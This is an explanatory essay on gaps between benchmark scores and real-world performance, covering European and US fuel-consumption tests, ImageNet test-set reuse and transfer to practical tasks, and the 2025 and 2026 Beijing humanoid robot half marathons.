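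Changes in driving are a more plausible explanation for the growing gap, but the tests of a Swiss motoring club are strong evidence against them. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a research review, confirms that driving style and traffic strongly affect consumption. They help to explain why a gap exists and why it differs between drivers, but they could explain its growth only if people had driven more wastefully every year. The club, Touring Club Schweiz, has tested about 20 popular models a year since 1996, driving each for some 3,000 km. It says that its driver and driving style have not changed, yet the gap in its tests rose by about 35 percentage points in two decades. The sample is small, but the gap rose as much as it did in the records of ordinary drivers.

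New technology accounts for some of the growth. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car halts, save a lot of fuel on the NEDC, in which the car stands still for a quarter of the time, but much less on a motorway. Hybrid drives also did better in this test than on the road. Both technologies save drivers fuel, but less than the official values indicate. The spread of air conditioning also contributed, because it increased fuel use only outside the laboratory.

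Tietge and colleagues consider the freedom in the test rules the main cause of the gap between laboratory and road fuel use. When independent laboratories measured road load coefficients, they found higher resistance than the manufacturers had reported. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap to these coefficients, and another attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. The two shares may overlap, so they can't be added together. The timing also fits this explanation, because the gap usually jumped when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a model and had it tested again. A change in driving habits would have affected old and new models alike.

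After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Manufacturers had met that year's target and the next one was not due until 2020, so they had less reason to exploit flexibilities in the test. This fits Goodhart's law, but other changes could also explain it. Buyers turned away from diesel cars, which had larger gaps than petrol cars, and the Volkswagen scandal drew attention to testing. Manufacturers may also have run out of flexibilities to exploit.

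### The replacement test and the fuel meters

The Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. Its cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h, with harder acceleration and less time stationary than in the previous test. The rules on weight, battery charge and road load are also stricter, though technicians still switch off the air conditioning.

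The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives a simple forecast of the gap between WLTP values and CO₂ emissions on the road. Road emissions were about 40% above NEDC values, and the same cars have values about 21% higher on the WLTP than on the NEDC, so a gap of about 16% should remain (1.40/1.21 ≈ 1.16). The ICCT also expected the gap to halve, but warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that new loopholes could let it grow again.

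To find out whether it does, the EU has required a fuel meter in every new car with an engine since 2021. The meter records the total fuel used and distance driven over the car's life. Garages read it during servicing, or the car transmits the data to the manufacturer. In the first results, for cars registered in 2021, petrol cars used 7.89 litres per 100 km instead of the official 6.38, a gap of 23.7%. Diesel cars used 6.88 litres instead of 5.82, a gap of 18.1%. But these results covered only 7% of the cars registered that year. The cars covered were heavier than average because a few manufacturers with wireless transmission supplied most of the data.

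Díaz and colleagues used later releases with 7.8 million cars and weighted them to match actual registrations.

| Gap by year of registration | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 17.8% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Diesel | 17.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Plug-in hybrid, petrol | 257% | 318% | 387% |
| Plug-in hybrid, diesel | 370% | 427% | 736% |

For ordinary petrol and diesel cars (including hybrids without a plug), the WLTP has clearly worked better than the NEDC. It is less certain whether the gap between their laboratory and road results is growing again. The data covers only 13% of the cars registered in 2023, and without the weighting that year's combined gap would be 22.9% instead of 19.2%. That difference is larger than the whole increase since 2021. Spritmonitor.de data also shows a slight upward trend, with a smaller gap of 11–12%. In Dutch fuel-card data, by contrast, TNO (2025)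 found that the gap fell from 2018 to 2022 before it rose. The Netherlands had meanwhile cut its daytime motorway limit from 130 to 100 km/h, which reduced emissions on the road by about 3%. Slower driving can therefore shrink the gap without any change to the cars or the test.

Official WLTP values can still mislead someone choosing between two cars. According to the European Commission, the average gap between official and on-road values for petrol cars registered in 2021 ranged from 10% to 32%, depending on the manufacturer. A car with an official value of 125 g/km and a gap of 32% would emit 165 g/km on the road. It would burn more fuel than a car with an official value of 140 g/km and a gap of 10%, which would emit 154 g/km.

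### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that its owner can charge from the mains. Its emissions depend mainly on how often the owner does so, which no test on rollers can measure. Regulators therefore assume a share of electric driving, the "utility factor" U, and calculate

official CO₂ = U × (CO₂ while the battery runs down) + (1 − U) × (CO₂ once it is empty)

For 2021–2023, the official test for plug-in hybrids assumed that 84% of distance was driven in electric mode, but the actual share was 27%, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) that New Atlas reported. Suppose a car emits no CO2 while its battery runs down and 170 g/km afterwards. Its official value is then 0.16 × 170 ≈ 27 g/km, but it emits 0.73 × 170 ≈ 124 g/km on the road, 4.6 times as much. The measured ratio for cars registered in 2023 was higher, about 5, because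 the engine also runs in electric mode, for instance when the driver accelerates hard or climbs a hill.

The assumed share of electric driving rises with the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official value even if the owner never plugs the car in. The European Environment Agency's newest fuel-meter data, released in 2026, cover 9 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that over the last two years of data, the average official value of new plug-in hybrids fell from 28 to 24 g/km, while their emissions on the road rose from 138 to 145. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but these averages come from meters in about 220,000 cars. T&E's *Still smoking* attributes the widening gap mainly to heavier and more powerful models with long electric ranges but electric motors too weak for them.

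Plug-in hybrids emit less CO₂ than petrol cars, but the difference is much smaller on the road than the test suggests. Official values for 2021 put petrol plug-in hybrids 72% below ordinary petrol cars. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study based on 7.7 million fuel meters, estimates that they emit 131 g/km on the road, 21% less than the 166 g/km for petrol cars. The gap between official and road emissions averages 99 g/km, or almost 24 tonnes of CO₂ per car over a life of 240,000 km. With 840,000 new plug-in hybrids a year, each year's cars will emit about 20 million tonnes more over their lifetimes than their official values imply, a total also reported in electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

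These cars also distort the average for all new cars. Díaz and colleagues found that official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Almost all of the reduction on the road came from fully electric cars. Among cars with an engine, including plug-in hybrids, the official average fell by 16% and the estimated average on the road fell by 1%.

The EU is correcting the utility factor in two steps, which T&E's *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs* dates to 2025 and 2027/28, with some extra time for existing models. In autumn 2026 the manufacturers' association was lobbying to cancel the second step. Manufacturers have already responded to the first by giving upgraded models longer electric ranges, which offset three-quarters of the rise in those models' official emissions that the correction would have caused. T&E regards this as evidence that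 better rules lead to better cars, but that is true only if owners use the extra range.

The Commission must also propose a mechanism to prevent the gap from growing further. Díaz and colleagues favour a version in which regulators would lower a manufacturer's future CO₂ targets in proportion to how much its gap had grown. Manufacturers would face no penalty for a constant gap, but would gain nothing by widening it.

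### Two numbers for the same car in the United States

American regulators deal with the problem by publishing two fuel-economy numbers. The first determines whether a manufacturer's fleet meets the legal standards. It comes from a city test and a highway test that date from the 1970s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not adjust it to real conditions, according to an EPA fact sheet. The second is for buyers and appears on the car's window label. Since model year 2008 it has been based on five tests, which the Department of Energy (2020) lists as city, highway, high speed with harder acceleration, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and cold weather.

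Manufacturers don't have to run all five tests on every model. They may instead convert the two old results with equations that the EPA has derived from cars that took all five. For model years from 2017, the equation for city driving is

label value = 1/(0.004091 + 1.1601/test result)

in miles per gallon (mpg). The highway equation has the same form, with 0.003191 and 1.2945. A car that achieves 40 mpg on the city test and 50 on the highway test therefore gets 30 and 34 on its label. Combined with weights of 55% for city and 45% for highway fuel use per mile, the car counts as 44 mpg under the standards and 32 mpg in the showroom.

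The old tests remain in use mainly because Congress ordered in 1975 that the standards for passenger cars be based on that year's test procedures, or on others that give comparable results. There is also a practical reason, which is that changing the test would in effect change the law. If the standard were 42 mpg, a fleet that averaged 44 on the old tests would pass, but the same fleet would fail with 32 if regulators switched to the label method. Buyers, however, want to know what they will spend on fuel, and the old number is far too optimistic for that. Keeping both methods, as some authorities do with an old and a new school test, preserves a record going back to the 1970s without misleading buyers. When the new labels came in, ACEEE's *New EPA Fuel Estimates* noted that they would have no direct effect on the fleet averages.

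The label's accuracy depends on the equations that convert the test results. If manufacturers learned to score better on the two old tests without matching gains on the road, the converted values would rise too, until the EPA compared the tests again and updated the equations. It did so for model year 2017, because the previous equations were based on cars from 2004–2006. Some values fell by 1–2 mpg, and the EPA revised the published figures for 2011–2016 cars so that buyers could compare them with newer ones.

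This system has matched fuel use on the road better than the European one did under the NEDC. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* summarises an ICCT comparison of several countries, which found that the gap grew much less in the United States and that the label values were very close to average consumption on the road. Stricter checking probably helped. Manufacturers test their own vehicles, but the EPA retests about 10–15% of them in its own laboratory. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty after the agency found that they had understated the road load of their cars, as European manufacturers had been able to do for years.

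The eCFR, the official online edition of the federal regulations, still included both numbers in June 2026. But Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero in July 2025, so the legal number now matters less to manufacturers.

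## Image recognition and the ImageNet test set

Companies rarely publish how often their image-recognition programs are wrong in daily use, so researchers have checked ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark, indirectly. Some rebuilt its test from new photographs. Every model's score fell, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Others tried leading ImageNet models on practical jobs such as spotting crop disease. On most of these jobs, newer models did little or no better than older ones.

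### Hidden answers and a common score

ImageNet's format came from speech recognition. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and found it prone to "glamor and deceit". His criticism ended most funding for translation and hurt speech research, which DARPA stopped funding for about ten years from the mid-1970s. DARPA returned to speech research in 1986 and made speech one of its common problems.

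It gave every laboratory the same recordings, with transcripts, for building its system. The government's standards laboratory, now called NIST, held back other recordings for the test and scored the results. The first tests took place in March 1987. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method.

A speaker at an American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting (AAAS, 2011) recalled that the tests began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" but also helped researchers communicate. Laboratories could see whose method worked, and newcomers could enter without collecting their own data. Liberman observed that error rates on such tasks typically fell by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they levelled off. Researchers could not have recognised an improvement of 1% without a common score.

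A field can use shared benchmarks only if its problems have clear answers and plenty of data, which also makes those problems easier for machines to learn. So although machine learning has succeeded mainly in fields that used benchmarks systematically, as advocates point out, this is weaker evidence for benchmarks than it seems.

Even in speech recognition, the test was easier than real use. Performance was typically two to four times worse in real use than in the evaluations, according to a slide from a talk in 2000 by ISIP, a speech research group. A system that got 10% of words wrong in the test would get 20–40% wrong for its users. The slide gives only this range, so we can't tell whether the gap was growing.

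### The ImageNet contest, 2010–2017

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They gathered pictures from the web, largely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. From 2010 researchers held a yearly contest using part of the collection. Contestants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including some 120 breeds of dog, and had to classify new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

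The main metric was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph of a dog on a sofa might be labelled only "sofa", and a program that guessed "dog" first would not really be wrong.

The winning errors below come from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

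| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 26% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 12% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The error fell by 30% a year on average, though the yearly drop ranged from under 10% to almost 50%. The biggest change of method came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors. Later winners were also neural networks. The first two results are not strictly comparable with the rest because the organisers changed some categories until 2012 and then kept the dataset fixed (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

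By 2017 the benchmark was nearly saturated. The four best teams that used only the official data were within 0.71 percentage points of each other, and the organisers ended the classification contest that year. Researchers kept using the photographs with a stricter metric, top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess.

In a famous comparison with people, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set, below the 5.1% of a person who had trained for the task. The human figure came from 1,500 photographs, so chance could move it by about a percentage point in either direction, far more than the difference of 0.16 points. Many of the person's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or forgetting that a category existed. The paper warned that the result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

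### Rebuilding the test

Contestants never saw the labels of the official test photographs, but most published work used the validation set, a separate 50,000 photographs with public labels. Researchers had tried designs on it for years and kept the ones that scored well, so they might have tuned their models to those particular photographs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this suspicion by building a new test set with the original procedure. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals. Online workers then saw grids of 48 pictures with a definition of one category and selected the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture.

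A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers hid some original photographs in the grids to learn how often workers selected them, then chose ten new photographs per category with similar frequencies. After removing wrongly labelled pictures by hand, they had a test of 10,000 photographs that no existing model could have been tuned to.

They ran more than 60 published models on it without retraining them. Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.

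| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the old test to 90% on the new one, about the level of the 2013 contest winner on the old test. By that measure, the drop was equal to roughly five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, except among those with nearly equal scores. ResNet-152 beat AlexNet by 21.8 points on the old test and 23.0 on the new one, so the old results correctly showed which model was better and closely matched the new difference between them.

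### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Let S be the score a model would get on an unlimited supply of photographs chosen like the original ones, and S′ its score on an unlimited supply chosen like the new ones. Then

old score − new score = (old score − S) + (S − S′) + (S′ − new score)

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the test, the second is the effect of differences in how people chose the photographs, and the third is chance. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point either way, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

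Tuning should have affected recent models most, because their designers could build on years of trial and error with the same photographs. The results show the opposite. The new accuracy is approximately

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

in percentage points. A model with 60% on the old test gets 46.4% on the new one and loses 13.6 points, while a model with 80% gets 68.6% and loses 11.4. Each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. European fuel tests had the reverse pattern under the NEDC, when most of the official improvement never reached the road.

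This is strong evidence that tuning did not increasingly inflate scores, though Recht and colleagues concede that it might have inflated every model's score by about the same number of points. They offer two reasons why years of reusing the test set did so little harm. Researchers mostly took notice of a score only when it beat the previous best, which limited what they could learn about the test photographs. Researchers also trained their networks in such similar ways that few of the possible designs could have fitted those photographs by luck.

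The remaining factor is the choice of photographs. To see how much it matters, the researchers assembled two more sets from the same pool, using pictures that more of the workers had selected.

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every picture at 0.7 or higher | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
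| Most frequently selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks published after AlexNet. An accuracy of 83% therefore depends partly on how workers filtered photographs around 2010, and a slightly different filter could make the same model look much better or worse.

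The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy. It may have been harder because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often a picture would be selected. Suppose 60% of all workers would select a certain picture. There is a one in six chance that at least eight out of ten will select it, which would make the picture seem clearer than it is. A fresh pool from Flickr contains many such borderline pictures, whereas the original test set had already been filtered once. Matching the two by measured frequency would then produce a harder test, even though the researchers followed the procedure.

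Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of why the order survives. Each program has a skill s, each photograph has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a program's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take two programs with skills 1.0 and 0.5, and let all photographs be equally difficult, so σ = 0. At difficulty 0 the programs score 84% and 69%. At difficulty 0.4 they score 73% and 54%. Both scores drop, the stronger program loses less, and the order can't change because Φ always rises with s.

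The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation. It depends on the assumption that a single number describes a program's skill on both tests. That is plausible for two sets of Flickr photographs with the same categories, but much less so for a different kind of job.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

A company that wants to recognise diseased leaves would take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further on its own pictures, since ImageNet has no such category. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) did this with 19 models and six practical datasets in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, adjusting the training settings extensively for each model.

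Across all models, from AlexNet at 57% accuracy on ImageNet to the best at 83%, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results. Most of that trend came from the weakest models. The table covers only models above 70%, and every metric is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Practical task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
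| Identifying animals from automatic cameras | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet brought half a point or less. One of these was the satellite task, which is weak evidence about ImageNet because nearly every model already scored above 98.5% and had little room to improve. There was more room on the eye task, where the winners of a public competition reached an agreement score of 0.936 with doctors' grades. When Fang and colleagues added more training pictures, larger images and artificial variations in colour and angle, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 only 0.890. Changing the training data helped more than switching to a model with a better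 ImageNet score.

The low correlations partly reflect the narrow range of models, since correlations weaken when the items compared are similar. Newer models also had a clearer advantage on skin cancer when the researchers counted correct diagnoses instead of using the competition's metric, which measures how well a model ranks malignant pictures above benign ones. Neither the range of models nor the choice of metric explains the cassava and eye results, where the gains were close to zero.

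*DeepGaze IIE* (2021) found a similar pattern on an unrelated task, predicting which parts of a picture people look at. Models that were better at ImageNet were also better at this task up to a point, but then the gains slowed, and the newest models did worse than some older ones. Early progress on ImageNet seems to have carried over to other tasks much more widely than later progress did.

Kornblith and others had earlier found that better ImageNet models did consistently better on 12 other datasets, all collected from the web like ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, because Flickr users photograph birds and meals in much the same way as the objects in ImageNet, while images from a microscope or a camera fixed to a tree look different. But visual resemblance to ImageNet is a poor predictor of which tasks benefit, since cassava leaves look more like ImageNet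 pictures than stained proteins do, yet the protein task benefited far more.

These results are consistent with those from the rebuilt test. Recht and colleagues kept the categories and trained models fixed and changed only the photographs, which shows whether the old scores depended on the particular pictures in the original test. Fang and colleagues changed the categories and the source of the pictures, and trained every model on the new task before testing it. That extra training may allow an older model to catch up, which can't happen on the rebuilt test because the models aren't trained further. A field can therefore make progress on its benchmark, confirmed on new photographs, that is of little use for a different task.

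Results on practical tasks may predict one another better than ImageNet accuracy does. On four of the six datasets, a model's average result on the other five was the better guide to its rank. Fang and colleagues propose using the average over such tasks as a benchmark, which would be more representative than a single test but take more resources to run.

### When rankings survive

The strongest evidence that ImageNet rankings hold on other data comes from a dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks and collected 1,000 pictures for each from a huge web archive. A program picked the pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels, so many were wrong.

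Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on the new pictures, with the same amount of tuning for each. The designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracies were much lower, at about 40–60% instead of 57–85%, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. They conclude that researchers would probably have developed the same designs if they had competed on a quite different dataset.

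The researchers tested only nine designs, which they picked because each had marked a notable advance. Large differences in quality are easier to reproduce than the small ones that separate most published models. ImageNot also resembles ImageNet in its size, its single label per picture and its reliance on the web. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings did not fully hold on smaller datasets when the networks were trained from scratch. Together with the results of Fang and colleagues, this suggests that rankings hold when the categories change and the labelling is careless, but may not hold on small, specialised collections.

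Salaudeen and Hardt limit the claim to comparing designs, not to scores as measures of what a model can do. In one of the studies they review, ordinary ImageNet models lost 40–45 points of accuracy on photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. In his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt adds that the stability doesn't extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

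Models can keep the same ranking even when some test labels are wrong, because the errors usually lower all models' scores similarly. If 10% of the labels are wrong and no model's answer matches a wrong label, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become scores of 81% and 72%. The difference shrinks from ten points to nine, but the more accurate model still ranks higher.

A test becomes a less reliable record of progress if testers respond to saturation by keeping only the pictures that current models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used 103 image classifiers and found that such selection raises the share of labelling errors in a test. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a model fails on all of those and on a tenth of the other 9,500 pictures. The new "hard" test then has 1,450 pictures, 34% of them mislabelled, and a program that recognised every object correctly would score only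 66%. The real proportion is hard to establish because only one person checked the labels for the study, and that person marked 28% of the pictures as unclear.

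## The Beijing half marathon for humanoid robots

Comparing humanoid robots usually means bringing them to one place, whereas any laboratory can download ImageNet's photographs and test a model on them the same afternoon. In April 2025 and April 2026, companies and universities brought their robots to Beijing E-Town, a technology district, where the robots ran a timed half marathon (21.0975 km). The 2026 winner was about three times as fast as the 2025 winner. The course, rules and entrants changed between the races, but these changes explain little of the improvement. But a fast time is poor evidence that a robot can fold laundry or assemble parts.

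### The results of 2025 and 2026

Twenty teams entered the first race. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives the winning time as 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, was a 1.8-metre robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center that needed three battery changes. Only six robots finished, according to Yang and Li's *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (2026). Only one of them needed no battery change, according to Ji's *钢铁跑手”如何挑战“体能极限* (2025).

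More than 100 teams entered the second race. The smartphone maker Honor, a newcomer to robotics, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds with a robot called Lightning. About 38% of the entries were autonomous, steering themselves with sensors and software, and operators steered the rest by remote control.

The winning time fell 69% between the two races, from 9,642 seconds to 3,026. The winner's average speed rose from 7.9 km/h to 25.1 km/h.

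### What changed between the races

The 2026 race covered the same distance as the 2025 race, but in roughly the opposite direction. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!* (2025) describes a route from Nanhaizi Park to a business park by Tongming Lake, whereas the 2026 race started next to the lake and finished in Nanhaizi Park. The first course had 14 turns of at least 90 degrees, as well as gravel, grass and cracked asphalt. Yang and Li report that the organisers added more bends and slopes for the second. A harder course would have slowed the robots, so the finishing times probably understate the improvement, and running one robot over both courses would show by how much.

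Reports disagree about the battery rules in 2025. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) mentions a ten-minute penalty for each battery change. But the state broadcaster CCTV, in a report carried by Huanqiu as *人形机器人挑战“半马” 冠军靠什么赢得比赛?* (2025), explained that the organisers had revised the rule so that the clock kept running during a battery change, and only replacing the whole robot carried a penalty of ten minutes or more. CCTV's version fits the times better. The organisers had planned a 7:30 start, and Tiangong Ultra crossed the line 2 hours and 41 minutes after that, at 10:11, so its official time could not have included half an hour of penalties.

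*Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (Yang, 2025) reported that the organisers had announced stricter penalties for battery changes and replacement robots for the 2026 race. Some teams had learned to change a battery in about ten seconds, according to *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (Digitimes, 2026). Part of the gain may therefore come from shorter stops. If Tiangong Ultra had spent five minutes on each of its three changes, which is only a guess, it would have been moving for 2:25:42, and Lightning would have been 2.9 times as fast on the move instead of 3.2 times.

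The organisers also restricted the support crews. In 2025 each team had three operators, and some engineers ran behind their robots holding computers (Du, 2025, *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon held in Beijing*). For 2026, *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (Sun, 2025) reported that operators would have to stay in vehicles unless they needed to get out, and that nobody could follow on foot. People could still help an autonomous robot in four kinds of situation, according to Li (2026). Lightning fell after hitting a barrier, and its crew had to put it back on its feet, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026).

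The most visible change was in the scoring. The rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). A remote-controlled Honor robot finished in 48:19, two minutes faster than the winner, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), but its time counted as 57:59. That put it behind Honor's two autonomous runners-up, which took about 51 and 53 minutes.

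The organisers chose this coefficient to encourage autonomy and did not present it as a measure of how much an operator helps. Its exact size did not affect first place, since any coefficient above 50:26/48:19 ≈ 1.04 would have produced the same champion. But it does affect the comparison with 2025, when, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), operators guided the robots throughout the race.

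| Comparison | 2025 | 2026 | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official winners | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2-fold |
| Fastest robots, without weighting | 2:40:42 | 48:19 | 3.3-fold |
| Winners, with the 2026 weighting in both years | 3:12:50 | 50:26 | 3.8-fold |

The second row is the best measure of running speed, because both robots had operators. The third row also credits autonomy, by an amount that depends on a number the organisers picked.

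The larger field also made a very fast robot more likely, but this effect is small. If the teams' speeds had followed the same bell curve in both years, the best of 100 would on average have been 0.64 standard deviations faster than the best of 20. For field size alone to explain the 17 km/h increase, the standard deviation would have to be 27 km/h, more than three times the speed of the 2025 winner.

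Winning times measure only the best robot's performance. Honor's machines took the first six places, according to Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* (2026), so the result depends heavily on one company. The share of robots that finish, which was 30% in 2025, would be a better guide to the whole field's reliability. Yang and Li report a record share for 2026 but don't give the figure. Because there had been only one earlier race, this means only that the share was above 30%.

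Later results from the World Humanoid Robot Games, also held in Beijing, in August of both years, support the main finding. The winning times in the table come from Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026).

| Event at the Games | 2025 | 2026 | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5-fold |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3-fold |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2.8-fold |

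Xinhua's *세계 휴머노이드 로봇 운동회, '완전 자율' 달리기로 기술력 겨룬다* (2026) reported that the rules changed here too, with the 400 and 1,500 metres becoming fully autonomous. This should have made fast times harder to achieve. Battery changes and road surfaces can hardly explain such gains in short track races, so most of the half marathon improvement must also come from better running.

The third half marathon is due on 18 April 2027. The organisers had not announced the detailed rules when registration opened in August 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). If they change the coefficient or the penalties again, observers can still compare unweighted times across years, provided the organisers publish those times and the number of finishers.

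### Why a public race is useful evidence

Before the race, outsiders mostly knew humanoid robots from the manufacturers' own videos. Suppose a robot completes a routine without falling 30% of the time. A company that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one without a fall (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), and viewers see only a successful attempt. In a race, the organisers choose the day, and the audience sees the falls. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) argues for the event mainly on the grounds that companies can't show only their best attempts and that results could be compared from year to year.

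The race doesn't completely remove this kind of selection. Honor had at least six robots on the course, and six attempts by a robot with a 30% success rate would produce at least one finisher 88% of the time. Reports that cover only the winner still show the best of several attempts, although in a race the other attempts are on record.

A long race also tests parts that a short demonstration barely strains. Yanran Ding, who teaches robotics at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors had long been good enough for short distances, but cooling limited them over longer ones. Honor cooled its motors by circulating liquid around them, using a system adapted from its smartphones. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who has spent most of his career training two-legged robots to walk, saw no scientific advance in how the robots moved. He attributed the improvement to "good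 old-fashioned engineering and investment", and noted that many robots broke in 2025 while the 2026 machines held together.

An Honor engineer told the Associated Press that the robot's cooling and reliable structure might carry over to industrial machines. Honor has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because a factory robot that overheats or breaks an ankle can't do its job, however good its software is.

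The race becomes an easier test of endurance as the robots get faster, because the distance is fixed. The winner had to keep going for 161 minutes in 2025 but only 50 in 2026, about a tenth of an eight-hour factory shift. Running faster strains the motors and joints more each minute, which offsets part of the difference. A race to see how far each robot gets in eight hours would test endurance for the same length of time every year.

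### What the running times leave out

In Scientific American, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt". His main objection was that people mistake performance for competence. Someone who runs a half marathon must have good balance, eyesight and stamina, so we reasonably expect that person to manage a crowded street, but a robot may be able to run the course and do nothing else. He pointed out that Lightning relied on a map and a support crew, and that the race did not show it was safe near people.

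Brooks's argument is a strong objection to the headlines about the human world record of 57:20, which Uganda's Jacob Kiplimo set in Lisbon in March 2026. Kiplimo didn't need handlers to pick him up, and the robots ran behind barriers that separated them from the human runners. But it doesn't undermine the comparison between the two robot races, because the claim that robots learned to run three times as fast in a year doesn't assume they are competent at anything else.

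Fern criticises the use of the word "autonomous". He accepts that the robots met the definition for this task, but compares them to early self-driving cars that could only follow a lane. The robots had the route in advance. According to Beijing Municipal Government (2025), the organisers had offered each team a personal helper whose services included mapping the course. A week before the race, more than 70 teams took part in an overnight rehearsal, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) calls a simulation of the entire event. A robot with a map of the course can succeed without the ability the test seems to require, just as an AI model can if its training data included the test questions.

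Fern would be more impressed by a robot that could find its way through a crowded market in "a brand-new location". The organisers could bring the race closer to that by keeping the distance and the types of terrain the same but revealing the route only on the day. Winning times would then vary a little more from year to year with the difficulty of the route, but that seems acceptable for a test that is supposed to encourage autonomy.

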